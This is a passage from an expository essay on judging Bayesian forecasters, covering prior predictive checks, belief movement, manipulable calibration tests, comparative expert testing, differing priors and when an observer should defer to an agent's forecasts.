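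Farmer and colleagues also tried much vaguer priors, and the typical interest rate error was almost the same size. Someone who criticizes the 1951 prior would therefore have to say which prior a sensible person should have had instead, without using what happened afterwards.

### How probable was the record by the agent's own prior?

An observer who knows the agent's prior can check how surprising the record is by that prior. The statistician George Box proposed this kind of check in 1980, and statisticians now call it a prior predictive check. The observer chooses a summary of the record, S, such as the distance between the average forecast and the average outcome. If its observed value is s, he calculates

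P(S ≥ s),

where P is the agent's prior before any of the record came in. For the 1,000 projects, this is 13%. For Pratt's forecaster, who saw at least 80 of 100 temperatures exceed his medians, it is about 6 in 10 billion. The calculation allows for shared uncertainty automatically, because the agent's prior already connects the projects through the growth rate.

The observer has to choose the summary before looking at the record, because any record looks improbable if it is described in enough detail. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^100. Trying many summaries is also misleading. If the observer runs 20 independent checks on an agent whose prior is correct, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a probability below 5%.

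This check has trouble catching vague priors. If the agent's prior for growth had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, it would have made the same forecasts and the same errors, but the probability of a miss of at least 3 would have been 76%. The agent would have passed because its prior allowed for such a wide range of growth rates. A completely flat prior, like the one in Lewellen and Shanken's basic model, gives no usable probabilities for the first dividend, so the observer can't run the check before that dividend.

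If a prior gave a very low probability to what happened, that is a good reason to doubt that the prior matches the world, but it is not proof of bad reasoning. A forecaster in 1951 could have given the interest rates of the early 1980s a tiny probability, and more than two centuries of history would have supported him. His prior would have failed Box's check 30 years later. Whether the prior was unreasonable depends on what he knew in 1951.

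### Beliefs that move too much

People rarely write down their priors, so an observer often can't run Box's check, but he may still see how their probabilities change. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the fact that a Bayesian who changes her mind must, on average, also become more certain. An agent is therefore suspicious if it keeps changing its mind without getting closer to an answer, or if it becomes very confident with hardly any change.

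Let p be the agent's probability for an event. Its movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p′ is the agent's next probability, then

E_P[(p′ − p)²] = E_P[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E_P[p′(1 − p′)].

Both steps hold because a Bayesian's expected next probability equals the current one. The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Summing both sides over time gives the same equality for any number of changes.

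In the original project example, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that a project is good, so its uncertainty is 0.25. A test result moves the probability to 0.8 or 0.2. Either result is a movement of 0.09 and reduces the uncertainty by the same amount, to 0.16. When the agent later learns the truth, the movement is 0.04 if the test was right and 0.64 if it was wrong. By the agent's own prior, the test has an 80% chance of being right, so the expected movement is 0.16, equal to the remaining uncertainty.

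This limits how much an agent can expect its opinion to swing. An agent that starts at 50% has only 0.25 of uncertainty to lose, so it can't expect more than 0.25 of total movement, however much evidence it will see. Each swing between 30% and 80% adds 0.25, so 20 such swings add 5. Because movement is never negative and its expected total is at most 0.25, the agent's own prior gave at most a 5% probability to a total of 5 or more. An observer can conclude this without knowing anything else about the prior.

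The equality holds under P but need not hold under T, so applying it to average movement across many real cases requires a stronger assumption. Suppose half of all projects are good, as the agent thinks, but the test is right only 60% of the time, not the 80% the agent assumes. The average movement is then 0.37, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The agent appears to overreact, although it updates correctly from its prior.

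The comparison can also miss a bad prior. If only 20% of projects are good and the test is as reliable as the agent thinks, the forecasts are too high by 1.92 on average. But the agent starts at 50%, so the movement depends only on how often the test is right. The movement averages 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty, so the agent passes.

### When the observer sees only actions

Sometimes an observer sees only the agent's choices, not its forecasts or the outcomes. An AI system that infers its users' preferences from their behaviour can be in this position. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether such an observer can detect that a user misperceives the results of his choices.

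In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among options that pay either 1 or 0. He updates by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from his beliefs. A biased user sees a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. He doesn't know this and takes what he sees at face value. An option that really pays with probability μ therefore seems to pay with probability

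ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, two options that pay 50% and 70% of the time seem to pay 45% and 59% of the time. An unbiased user with the same prior, whose options really do pay 45% and 59% of the time, would see successes at the same rates as the biased user and respond to them in the same way. Every possible sequence of choices is therefore as probable for one user as for the other.

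Therefore, no method that uses only the choices can tell the users apart, however long the observer watches. An observer who starts out thinking the users are equally likely will always think so. Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where several classification methods given up to 800 choices did no better than guessing.

However, the unbiased user's forecasts are much better than the biased user's. After trying the better option many times, both will value it at about 0.59, which is correct for the unbiased user but 0.11 too low for the biased one. An observer who could also see the real payoffs would eventually notice the difference.

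The proof covers only users with the same prior and a bias that never changes. Confirmation bias does change, because a user who already expects success is more likely to mistake a failure for a success. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching, but they prove that, under certain conditions, he can detect it by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while the biased one sees many of the failures as successes and stays with it. In their simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to make the total variation distance between the two users' next choices at least 0.9, though they consider even that many too disruptive for real users. Forced failures don't expose a fixed bias with v = 0, because that user sees every failure correctly and reacts as an unbiased user would.

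## Does a good record show that the forecasts can be trusted?

Calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, because a forecaster who knows almost nothing can be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster with a good overall record can also be wrong in the cases that matter most to a decision.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Foster and Hart point out that both are calibrated, although only the first is useful. Their Brier scores differ, at 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

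As in the project example, the Brier score is the sum of the calibration score, K, and the refinement score, R. To see why, take all the days with the same forecast c, and let ā be the share of them on which it rained. If a is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, then

average of (a − c)² = (ā − c)² + average of (a − ā)².

The cross term vanishes because the differences a − ā add up to zero. Averaging over all days turns the first term on the right into K and the second into R. The table includes a third forecaster, who knows the pattern but is too cautious.

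| Forecast before rain | Forecast before a dry day | K | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The cautious forecaster is the only miscalibrated one, but he scores much better than the one who always says 50%. A constant forecast of 50% again doesn't help the concert organizer, who gains 10 on a dry day and loses 10 on a wet one, choose a day. When the cautious forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain, the organizer expects 5 from a concert and gets 10, so he picks the right days even though his expected value is wrong.

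A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. If rain were as unpredictable as a fair coin, nobody could expect to score below 0.25, and a forecaster who always said 50% would do as well as any expert. An observer who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether a forecaster who scores 0.25 is ignorant.

### Passing a test without any knowledge

Forecasters who know how they will be judged can do well without knowing anything about the weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example in which the tester compares only the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster adds up his past forecasts. If the total is below the number of rainy days so far, he forecasts a 100% chance of rain. If it is above, he forecasts 0%, and if the two are equal, he forecasts 50%. From the first day on, the total differs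 from the number of rainy days by exactly half a day. After 100 days, his average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

Foster and Vohra's method of forecasting partly at random does the same for the full calibration test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem affects far more than calibration. Suppose that a test meets these conditions:

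- It ends by a fixed date.
- A true expert, who forecasts the real probabilities, passes with a probability of at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are.
- The result depends only on the forecasts the forecaster actually made and the outcomes that followed.

Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with 95% probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes, by choosing his forecasts at random in a suitable way. The proof treats the test as a game.

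1. An opponent chooses the weather and the forecaster chooses the forecasts. The forecaster wins if he passes.
2. Suppose the opponent has to reveal his plan first. The plan may be random, but it still gives a probability to every sequence of weather. The forecaster can use those probabilities as his forecasts. He is then a true expert, so he passes with a probability of at least 95%.
3. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomize can do as well by moving first in such a game as by moving second. The forecaster therefore has a random plan that passes with a probability of 95% against any weather.

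Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline, with an arbitrarily small reduction in the probability of passing. Shmaya proved a similar result for essentially any test that a mathematician could define explicitly, even with unlimited data. Penalties don't solve the problem either. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if a true expert would always accept a contract that punishes failure, an ignorant forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case would accept it too.

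A forecaster can also pass other kinds of test by choosing forecasts at random. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which the forecaster passes if he gave the actual weather a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the test lasts three days and the benchmark gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1/7. He passes unless the weather follows the sequence he ruled out, so his chance of passing is 7/8. In a ten-day test, it is over 99.9%.

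Keeping the test secret only partly helps. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests, and the theorem covers such a mixture. But this works only if the forecaster knows how likely each test is, and Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy has a guaranteed chance of passing every possible test.

These results concern forecasters who are trying to pass. An ignorant forecaster who says what he thinks will often fail. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. How strongly a pass suggests expertise therefore depends on what kind of non-expert might have passed instead. If true experts pass 95% of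 the time and honest but ignorant forecasters pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the expert by 9.5. If the alternative is someone who has designed his forecasts to pass, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

### Comparing rival experts

A tester can avoid Sandroni's result by comparing two forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of them is a true expert, a simple test can identify which one in a fixed time and with any desired reliability.

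Such a test can divide the probability that the rival gave to the whole record by the probability that the expert gave it. If the expert's probabilities are the true ones, this ratio averages at most 1, whatever the rival forecasts, so the chance that the record will favour him by 20 to 1 or more is at most 5%. If their forecasts differ much, the record will usually favour the expert strongly. Suppose the expert gives the actual outcome 80% on 40 of 50 days and 20% on the other ten, while the rival always says 50%. The record then favours the expert by about 15,000 to 1. The rival can avoid falling behind only by forecasting much as the expert does, and then his forecasts are nearly as good.

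In Sandroni's game, the forecaster becomes a true expert by learning the opponent's random plan. Knowing the plan is not enough when there is a rival, because the plan might begin by drawing one of several sets of probabilities, and a real expert knows which one was drawn.

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose "cross-calibration", which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the others make. In the example of alternating rain, the forecaster who always says 50% fails at once, because it rains every time his rival says 100%. A true expert is guaranteed to pass. False experts fail under all but a "meagre" set of true distributions, but such a set can still have a high probability, like those in Belot's argument.

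### Restricting the theories or asking for more of them

Tests also become harder to fool if the tester rules out some theories in advance. Pomatto proves that this works exactly when there is a prior over the allowed theories under which a Bayesian's forecasts are far, in total variation distance, from those of every allowed theory. The tester can then compare the forecaster's predictions with those of this hypothetical Bayesian.

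Suppose everyone accepts that a coin has a constant bias and that its tosses are independent. The forecaster must name the bias, and the imaginary Bayesian starts with every bias equally likely. If 650 of 1,000 tosses land heads, a forecaster who said 65% gave that record about 26 times the probability the Bayesian gave it. An expert who knows the bias passes about 99% of the time. Someone who is guessing passes only if the guess is within about four percentage points of the observed share of heads, so a random guess has roughly an 8% chance.

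Under this restriction, even a correct theory fails automatically if it is outside the allowed class. Olszewski and Sandroni add that a tester who knew this much about the process could often work out the rest from the data. In the coin example, she could count the heads. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) allows a wider class. The expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and the tester checks that prediction.

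*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) instead gives the tester her own prior. To pass, the forecaster must assign the record a higher probability than she does, and his forecasts must keep differing from hers. A true expert fails only when she would have learned the true probabilities quickly without him. An ignorant forecaster passes with probability zero under her prior, so this guarantee depends on how good her prior is.

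The tester can also ask for a complete theory, which specifies the forecasts for every possible future, including those that never happen. It might include the chance of rain on Wednesday if Tuesday is wet, even if Tuesday turns out dry. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, prove that some tests of complete theories pass a true expert with probability one and can't be fooled by randomizing. For any random plan an ignorant forecaster uses, there are uncountably many sequences on which he is certain to fail. Their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of their own.

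A Bayesian agent with an explicit prior already has a complete theory, so an observer could apply such a test to it. But uncountably many sequences can have a total probability of zero, so the guarantee doesn't establish how likely an ignorant forecaster is to fail. Dekel and Feinberg's tests can reject a theory in finite time but never pass one, so an agent that hasn't failed yet could still fail later.

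### Which calibration makes the totals right?

Even if the forecaster is honest, the usual calibration check can miss large errors in expected value. Suppose a firm has 20 projects. Ten are small and worth 1 if they succeed, and the other ten are large and worth 100. A failure is worth nothing. The firm gives each project a 50% chance of success, and ten of the 20 succeed.

| Projects | Expected successes | Actual successes | Expected total | Actual total |
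|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Ten large | 5 | 2 | 500 | 200 |
| All 20 | 10 | 10 | 505 | 208 |

The probabilities are calibrated over all 20 projects, but the firm receives less than half of what it expected. Its forecasts of *value* are not calibrated, because the large projects had an expected value of 50 each and brought in 20.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a condition on the probabilities that rules this out. Group together all the events that would bring the same utility if they happened. In each group, the probabilities must add up to the number of events that did happen. The same must hold when the events are grouped by the utility they would bring if they did *not* happen. The total expected utility then equals the total realized utility:

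Σ [p_i u_i(1) + (1 − p_i) u_i(0)] = Σ [y_i u_i(1) + (1 − y_i) u_i(0)].

Here p_i is the forecast probability of event i, y_i is 1 if it happens and 0 if not, and u_i(1) and u_i(0) are the corresponding utilities. The total is the sum of each utility level multiplied by the number of times it occurs, so the equation holds because the condition makes the expected and actual numbers equal at every level. The totals could match even without the condition, since errors at different levels could cancel. But when the condition holds, the agent also knows how often each utility will occur, which matters if it wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

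In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day gives a loss of 1, getting caught in the rain without one gives a loss of 3, and the other two combinations give no loss. Carrying an umbrella is therefore best when the chance of rain is above 25%. To predict the total loss correctly, the forecasts need to be calibrated only over the umbrella days as a whole and over the other days as a whole. If 20 umbrella days have a forecast of 30% and 20 have a forecast of 70%, the predicted total loss is still correct if it rains on half of the days at each forecast.

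Someone with different costs would use a different threshold and divide the days differently. Forecasts that are calibrated at every value are calibrated for every such division. It then follows from Höltgen's result that the threshold with the highest expected total also has the highest actual total.

But over ten days there are 1,024 possible policies for carrying an umbrella, and one of them is to carry it on exactly the days when it rains. The expected totals would be right for all 1,024 only if the forecasts were perfect, with 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one. Whether forecasts are calibrated enough therefore depends on which policies the agent is comparing.

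### Measuring calibration from a finite record

An observer who doesn't know how people will use the forecasts needs a more general check. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for a measure of miscalibration that an observer can estimate from a sample and that gives an upper limit on how much anyone could lose by acting on the forecasts. They measure the loss as swap regret, which is how much better a decision-maker could have done by always replacing one action with another, for example by taking an umbrella on every day he had left it at home.

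They show that no measure can do both if people act on the exact forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No forecast occurs twice, so in any sample each one is followed by rain either every time or never. Suppose the decision-maker names a number, and his utility is 1 minus its squared distance from the outcome. In hindsight, he could have raised his average utility by at least 1/9 by replacing every forecast with the outcome that followed it. This holds for a record of any length, so a measure that covered this loss would always assign a serious error to a perfect forecaster.

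Their solution is to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that the same forecast comes up many times. A finer grid loses less information but leaves fewer cases at each value. Their measure, called SCDL, uses a grid whose spacing roughly matches the measured miscalibration. If utilities run from 0 to 1, people who act on suitably rounded forecasts have a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL. An SCDL of 0.02 therefore limits swap regret to 0.08 per decision.

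An observer needs roughly four times as much data to halve the error in estimating SCDL, and about eight times as much for the best earlier measures that offer the same protection. An alternative, cutoff calibration error, is also quick to estimate, but it protects only against mistakes that one can fix by raising or lowering forecasts without changing their order.

SCDL is useful for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella, where the utility depends on one action and one event. Its guarantee doesn't cover a choice among ten projects that each have their own forecast.

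### Calibrated on every option, too high on the chosen ones

Suppose a firm gets two offers each month and accepts the one with the higher forecast. In 100 boom months, each offer has a forecast of 8 and is worth 10. In 100 ordinary months, one has a forecast of 8 but is worth 4, and the other has a forecast of 2 and is worth 2.

| Offers | Number | Average forecast | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
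| All offers forecast at 8 | 300 | 8 | 8 |
| All offers forecast at 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Offers the firm accepts | 200 | 8 | 7 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated over all 400 offers, but the firm expects 1,600 from those it accepts and receives 1,400. Each boom month adds two good offers to the full record, but the firm can accept only one of them. Offers from ordinary months therefore make up a larger share of the accepted offers than of the full record.

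The firm chooses the better offer whenever the two differ, so it is wrong only about how much it will earn. It could find this mistake by checking its accepted offers separately or, as in cross-calibration, by grouping offers by both forecasts. An offer forecast at 8 is worth 10 when the other offer is also forecast at 8, but only 4 when the other is forecast at 2.

### From familiar cases to new ones

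A good record is evidence about future forecasts if the past and future cases come from the same population and the past ones are a fair sample of it. Höltgen uses a standard inequality to show how strong the evidence is. If an agent's probabilities are too high by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population, at most about 11% of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below five points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would.

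These figures apply to the population as a whole and are weak evidence about an unusual part of it. Suppose 1% of the projects that an agent forecasts at 8 are of a new kind that is worth 3 on average. This lowers the average worth of all projects with that forecast by only 0.05. If each project is worth either 10 or 0, the average of 1,000 of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the observer would probably not notice. But if the firm trusts the agent's good record and invests only in the new kind, the forecasts it relies on will be too high by 5 on average.

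If the record contains no projects of the new kind, it can't reveal errors in forecasts about them. Two agents might agree about every familiar project, and so have identical records, but value the new kind at 8 and 1. The record supports both agents equally, so an observer choosing between them needs some other reason to think that the new projects resemble the old ones, such as knowledge of how they work.

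## What should an observer with a different prior make of the agent's forecasts?

If an agent has no relevant track record, an observer may have only his own prior to judge its forecasts by. The agent can judge the observer the same way, and each will find the other biased.

### Mirror-image verdicts

In the original project example, suppose an observer trusts the test as much as the agent does but thinks that only 20% of projects are good. After a pass, he forecasts 5 and the agent forecasts 8, so each finds the other off by 3, in opposite directions. In general, if V_P and V_Q are their forecasts from the same evidence X, then

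E_Q[U − V_P | X] = V_Q − V_P and E_P[U − V_Q | X] = V_P − V_Q.

For any given test result, the observer and the agent expect errors of equal size and opposite sign in each other's forecasts, but the averages of these expected errors can differ. On average, the observer expects the agent's forecast to be 1.92 too high, while the agent expects the observer's to be 2.21 too low. The agent's figure is larger because the agent expects more projects to pass, and the two forecasts differ most after a pass.

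The agent and the observer also each expect to be more accurate than the other. Their disagreement shows that at least one of their priors doesn't match the real projects, but not which one, and both are wrong if 35% of projects are good.

### Agreeing to disagree

People who disagree have often just seen different evidence. Suppose the agent and the observer both start from 50% and each runs a separate test on the same project. The project passes the agent's test and fails the observer's, so the agent forecasts 8 and the observer forecasts 2. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel, and both forecast 5.

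In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing openly. His theorem requires their forecasts to be common knowledge, which means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. If so, the forecasts are equal. The proof is short:

1. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. M is made up of separate pieces of evidence the agent might have, and its forecast is v for every one of them, since otherwise v wouldn't be common knowledge.
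2. Averaging over those pieces gives E_P[U | M] = v.
3. The same reasoning for the observer, with forecast v′, gives E_Q[U | M] = v′.
4. If P and Q are the same, v and v′ are two names for one number.

Two people can agree on a forecast and still leave evidence unused. If two fair coins are tossed and each person sees a different one, both will give a 50% chance that the coins match, and neither will learn anything from hearing the other's forecast. If they shared what they saw, they would know whether the coins match.

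If the observer's prior is 20% again, he forecasts 0.59 after his failed test. When he hears the agent's forecast of 8, he infers a pass and returns to 2. The agent hears 0.59, infers a fail, and moves to 5. Neither has anything left to learn from the other, yet their forecasts still differ by 3. The agent would buy the project from the observer for 3.5, and each would expect to gain 1.5. When two people update correctly and their disagreement is common knowledge, they must have different priors.

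Many economists have considered such differences irrational because they think people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Stephen Morris examined the case for this view in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) and did not find it compelling. Coherence doesn't require a common prior, as Kadane's forecaster showed. Experience can bring opinions together, but mostly where people share a long record. Economists also worry that a theory that allows any mix of priors could explain anything. That is a reason to choose models carefully, but it has little bearing on what rational people may believe.

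Disagreement alone counts equally against the observer's prior and the agent's. To call the agent's prior unreasonable, the observer therefore needs a further argument, such as evidence the agent has ignored.

### Why other people look too optimistic

Differing priors can make everyone look overoptimistic to everyone else, even if nobody is optimistic by temperament. Van den Steen (2004) explains in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that someone who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances he overestimates than one whose chances he underestimates.

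Suppose there are n possible actions, and each person's probability of success for each action is an independent draw from anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The chance that all n of a person's probabilities are below x is xⁿ, so the highest of them averages

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

With ten actions to choose from, people give the one they choose a 91% chance of success on average. A second person, whose probabilities are unrelated to the first person's choice, gives that action 50% on average and so thinks the first person is too optimistic by 41 percentage points. When the second person chooses, the first thinks the same of him. With 100 actions, the chooser's average rises to 99% and the other person's stays at 50%.

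This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that there may be no true probabilities for anyone to overestimate. The size of the gap depends on how closely the priors are related. If there is an even chance that two people have identical priors, the second person gives the chosen action about 70% on average.

*Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) showed that people subject to this effect attribute their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck more than an outsider would. Suppose the right action succeeds 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The agent gives odds of 10 to 1 that it has chosen the right action, and the observer gives even odds. If the action fails, Bayes' rule divides both odds by four. The agent still thinks there is a 71% chance that it chose correctly and was unlucky, while the observer now puts that chance at 20%. The agent may well switch to its second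 favourite of ten actions, which it gave an 82% chance, on average, of being right. It will then be nearly as confident as it was at first, and the observer will be as doubtful as before.

A related mechanism makes people too sure of their estimates. According to Van den Steen's *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (2011), an agent gives more weight to the sources whose precision it overestimates. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity. The observer thinks both have a precision of 1, where precision is one divided by the variance of the noise. The agent thinks one has a precision of 1.5 and the other 0.5, so agent and observer agree on the average precision. The agent gives the instruments weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and calculates a variance of 0.5 for the combined estimate. By the observer's figures, the variance is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the agent is too confident in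 the result. It would be equally overconfident if it had overestimated the other instrument's precision instead.

### When the most confident agent wins

An observer often meets agents that have already beaten others in an auction or a board-meeting argument. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) studies competitions that the most confident agent wins. The agents are all Bayesian and see the same data, but they disagree about which variables matter. Each uses its own prior to calculate its expected squared forecasting error, and the agent with the smallest expected error wins.

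That figure combines how much random noise the agent thinks there is with how unsure it is of its own model's coefficients. An agent with few variables has few coefficients to learn, so it needs only a little data to become confident.

In one example, Dr. A thinks that only one of 100 variables matters, Dr. B considers all 100, and they have five observations. Suppose the variables are unrelated to each other and have the same variance. Both doctors expect the variables to account for a variance of 10 in the outcome, and both are fairly sure that noise adds 1, so before seeing any data they both expect a squared error of 11. Five observations typically reduce Dr. A's expected error to about 1.2. Dr. B is unsure about 100 things, and five observations can settle at most five of them, so her expected error falls only to about 10.5.

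If all 100 variables really matter equally, Dr. A has left out nearly all of them, and her squared error will average at least 10.9. Suppose she and Dr. B bid for an asset worth 20 minus the winner's squared error, and the winner pays the loser's bid. Dr. A bids 18.8 and Dr. B bids 9.5, so Dr. A wins and pays 9.5 for an asset worth at most 9.1 to her on average.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with a single observation and a standard type of prior, the winner always uses exactly one variable. With a lot of data, agents that leave out a relevant variable stop winning, because they can see how badly their models fit. Agents that include irrelevant variables can still win sometimes, however much data there is. Their models fit almost exactly as well as the true one, so small differences, including differences in their priors, determine who wins.

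The observer should therefore ask how he came to notice the agent. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare this to entrepreneurs, who may be optimistic because optimists start companies, rather than because running a company makes people optimistic. If the observer noticed the agent because it was confident by its own prior, that confidence is poor evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

### The forecast as evidence

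A forecast gives an observer reason to change her mind when it reflects something she doesn't know. In the auction, Dr. B's low bid gives Dr. A no such reason. They have seen the same data, and if she knows Dr. B's prior, she could have predicted the bid.

In the 1970s, Peter Morris proposed that a decision-maker should treat an expert's opinion like any other data, and update on it by Bayes' rule. Lindley, Tversky and Brown took a similar approach in 1979 to people whose stated probabilities don't obey the laws of probability. On this view, an observer who hears the forecast v should expect the project to be worth E_Q[U | V = v]. For projects that are either good or bad, he calculates

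Q(good | forecast v) ∝ Q(good) × Q(forecast v | good).

The agent's prior affects only the last term, because it helps determine which forecast the agent makes after each test result. An observer who thinks the prior is poor can still learn from the forecast.

Suppose the observer is right that 20% of projects are good, but only the agent sees the test result. Without the agent's forecast, the observer values every project at 2. If the agent forecasts 8, the observer infers that the project passed and raises his forecast to 5. He moves halfway towards the agent because the agent has better information but starts from a worse prior.

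If the agent forecasts 2, the observer should lower his own forecast from 2 to 0.59, because an agent this optimistic forecasts 2 only when a project has failed the test. Averaging the two forecasts, a common way to handle disagreement, would leave the observer at 2 and ignore the test result.

For values that follow a bell curve, the normal model's calibration line gives this correction for every forecast, with Q in place of T. The correction is only as accurate as Q. If half of all projects are in fact good, the agent's 8 was right and the observer's 5 is too low.

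To infer the evidence from the forecast, the observer also needs to know the agent's prior. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is a wild optimist who starts at 94% and forecasts 8 for projects that *fail*. Then a good project leads to a forecast of 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a bad one does with probability 0.26. After hearing a forecast of 8, the observer raises his own expected value only to about 4.2.

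A prior can also contain information. The agent may have arrived at 50% because 50 of the last 100 projects it saw were good. If the observer's 20% rests on the equivalent of two good projects out of ten, he should combine the records and put the share at 52/110, or about 47%. After a pass he would then forecast 7.8, and the disagreement almost disappears. An apparent clash of priors may therefore be a difference in experience, which people can resolve by talking, according to Aumann's theorem. So the observer has reason to ask the agent where its prior came from.

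### If the observer doubts the test

The observer may not believe the agent's description of its evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show how a Bayesian can allow for this. Suppose someone is told that a signal s occurs with probability σ(s | ω) when the true state is ω. If he doesn't fully believe it, he updates as if the probability were

τ σ(s | ω) + (1 − τ) ρ(s | ω),

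where τ is his degree of trust, from 0 to 1, and ρ describes how he thinks signals arise if the description is false.

Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that the test is worthless and passes half of all projects at random. He gives a good project a 65% chance of passing and a bad one 35%. A pass raises his forecast from 2 to 3.2. If he trusted the test completely, it would rise to 5. He is following Bayes' rule, though he seems to underreact to evidence to someone who takes the test at face value.

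Noor and Yang distinguish complete trust from doubt by one property, which is that only the ratio of the probabilities matters to someone with complete trust. If 0.8% of good projects and 0.2% of bad ones earn a gold star, a star is as informative as a pass, because the ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases. A doubter also cares how rare the signal is supposed to be. If he thinks a worthless test would give stars to 5% of projects, he will usually attribute a star to a worthless test, and his forecast rises only to 2.2. Noor and Yang compare this to an email in which a colleague asks for money, a request so unlikely that it suggests a scam. They prove that someone who lacks the ratio property but keeps the other standard properties of Bayesian updating must update by the formula above.

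This kind of doubt also produces a form of confirmation bias. The observer expects a genuine test to pass only 32% of projects, so a pass lowers his probability that the test is genuine from 50% to 39%, and a fail raises it to 58%. The agent expects half of all projects to pass, so neither result would change the agent's probability that the test is genuine. Two coherent people can therefore come to trust different sources, because each favours those that report what he expected.

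### When to let the agent decide

Often the observer can't hear the forecast and then make up his own mind. He has to decide in advance whether to leave a choice to the agent. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, describe the relation between two people's probabilities that would justify this, and call it total trust. The observer totally trusts the agent if, for every quantity Y and every number t,

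E_Q[Y | E_P[Y | X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

Under this condition, if the observer learns that the agent's expected value for something is at least t, his own expected value for it is then at least t too. It follows that if he learns that the agent's is at most t, his own is at most t. The condition concerns the forecast the agent actually makes, whereas Dorst's Deference condition concerns the confidence that a person's evidence warrants.

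Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, total trust is equivalent to being willing to let the agent make any decision. That means the observer expects to do at least as well if the agent chooses for him, using its own probabilities and his utilities, as he would by choosing without the agent's help. With two options, the proof that trust is enough is short. Let Y be the first option's utility minus the second's. The agent picks the first option when its expected value for Y is at least 0. By total trust, the observer's expected value for Y, given that the agent picks the first option, is also at least 0, so he expects to do at least as well as by always taking the second option. The same argument with the options swapped shows that he also expects to do at least as well as by always taking the first.

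The observer in the last example doesn't totally trust the agent, because he expects only 5 when he learns that its forecast is at least 8. The table shows his average profits per project, by his own prior, if he can buy a project at a fixed price. His prior here matches the real projects.

| Price | Observer decides without the agent | Agent decides | Observer hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
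| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |

At a price of 3, the agent buys only the projects that pass, which are worth 5, and the observer is glad to have let it choose. At a price of 6, it buys the same projects at a loss. This problem arises only at prices between 5 and 8, where the agent thinks a project that passed is a bargain and the observer doesn't, so he could safely let the agent spend up to 5 on a project.

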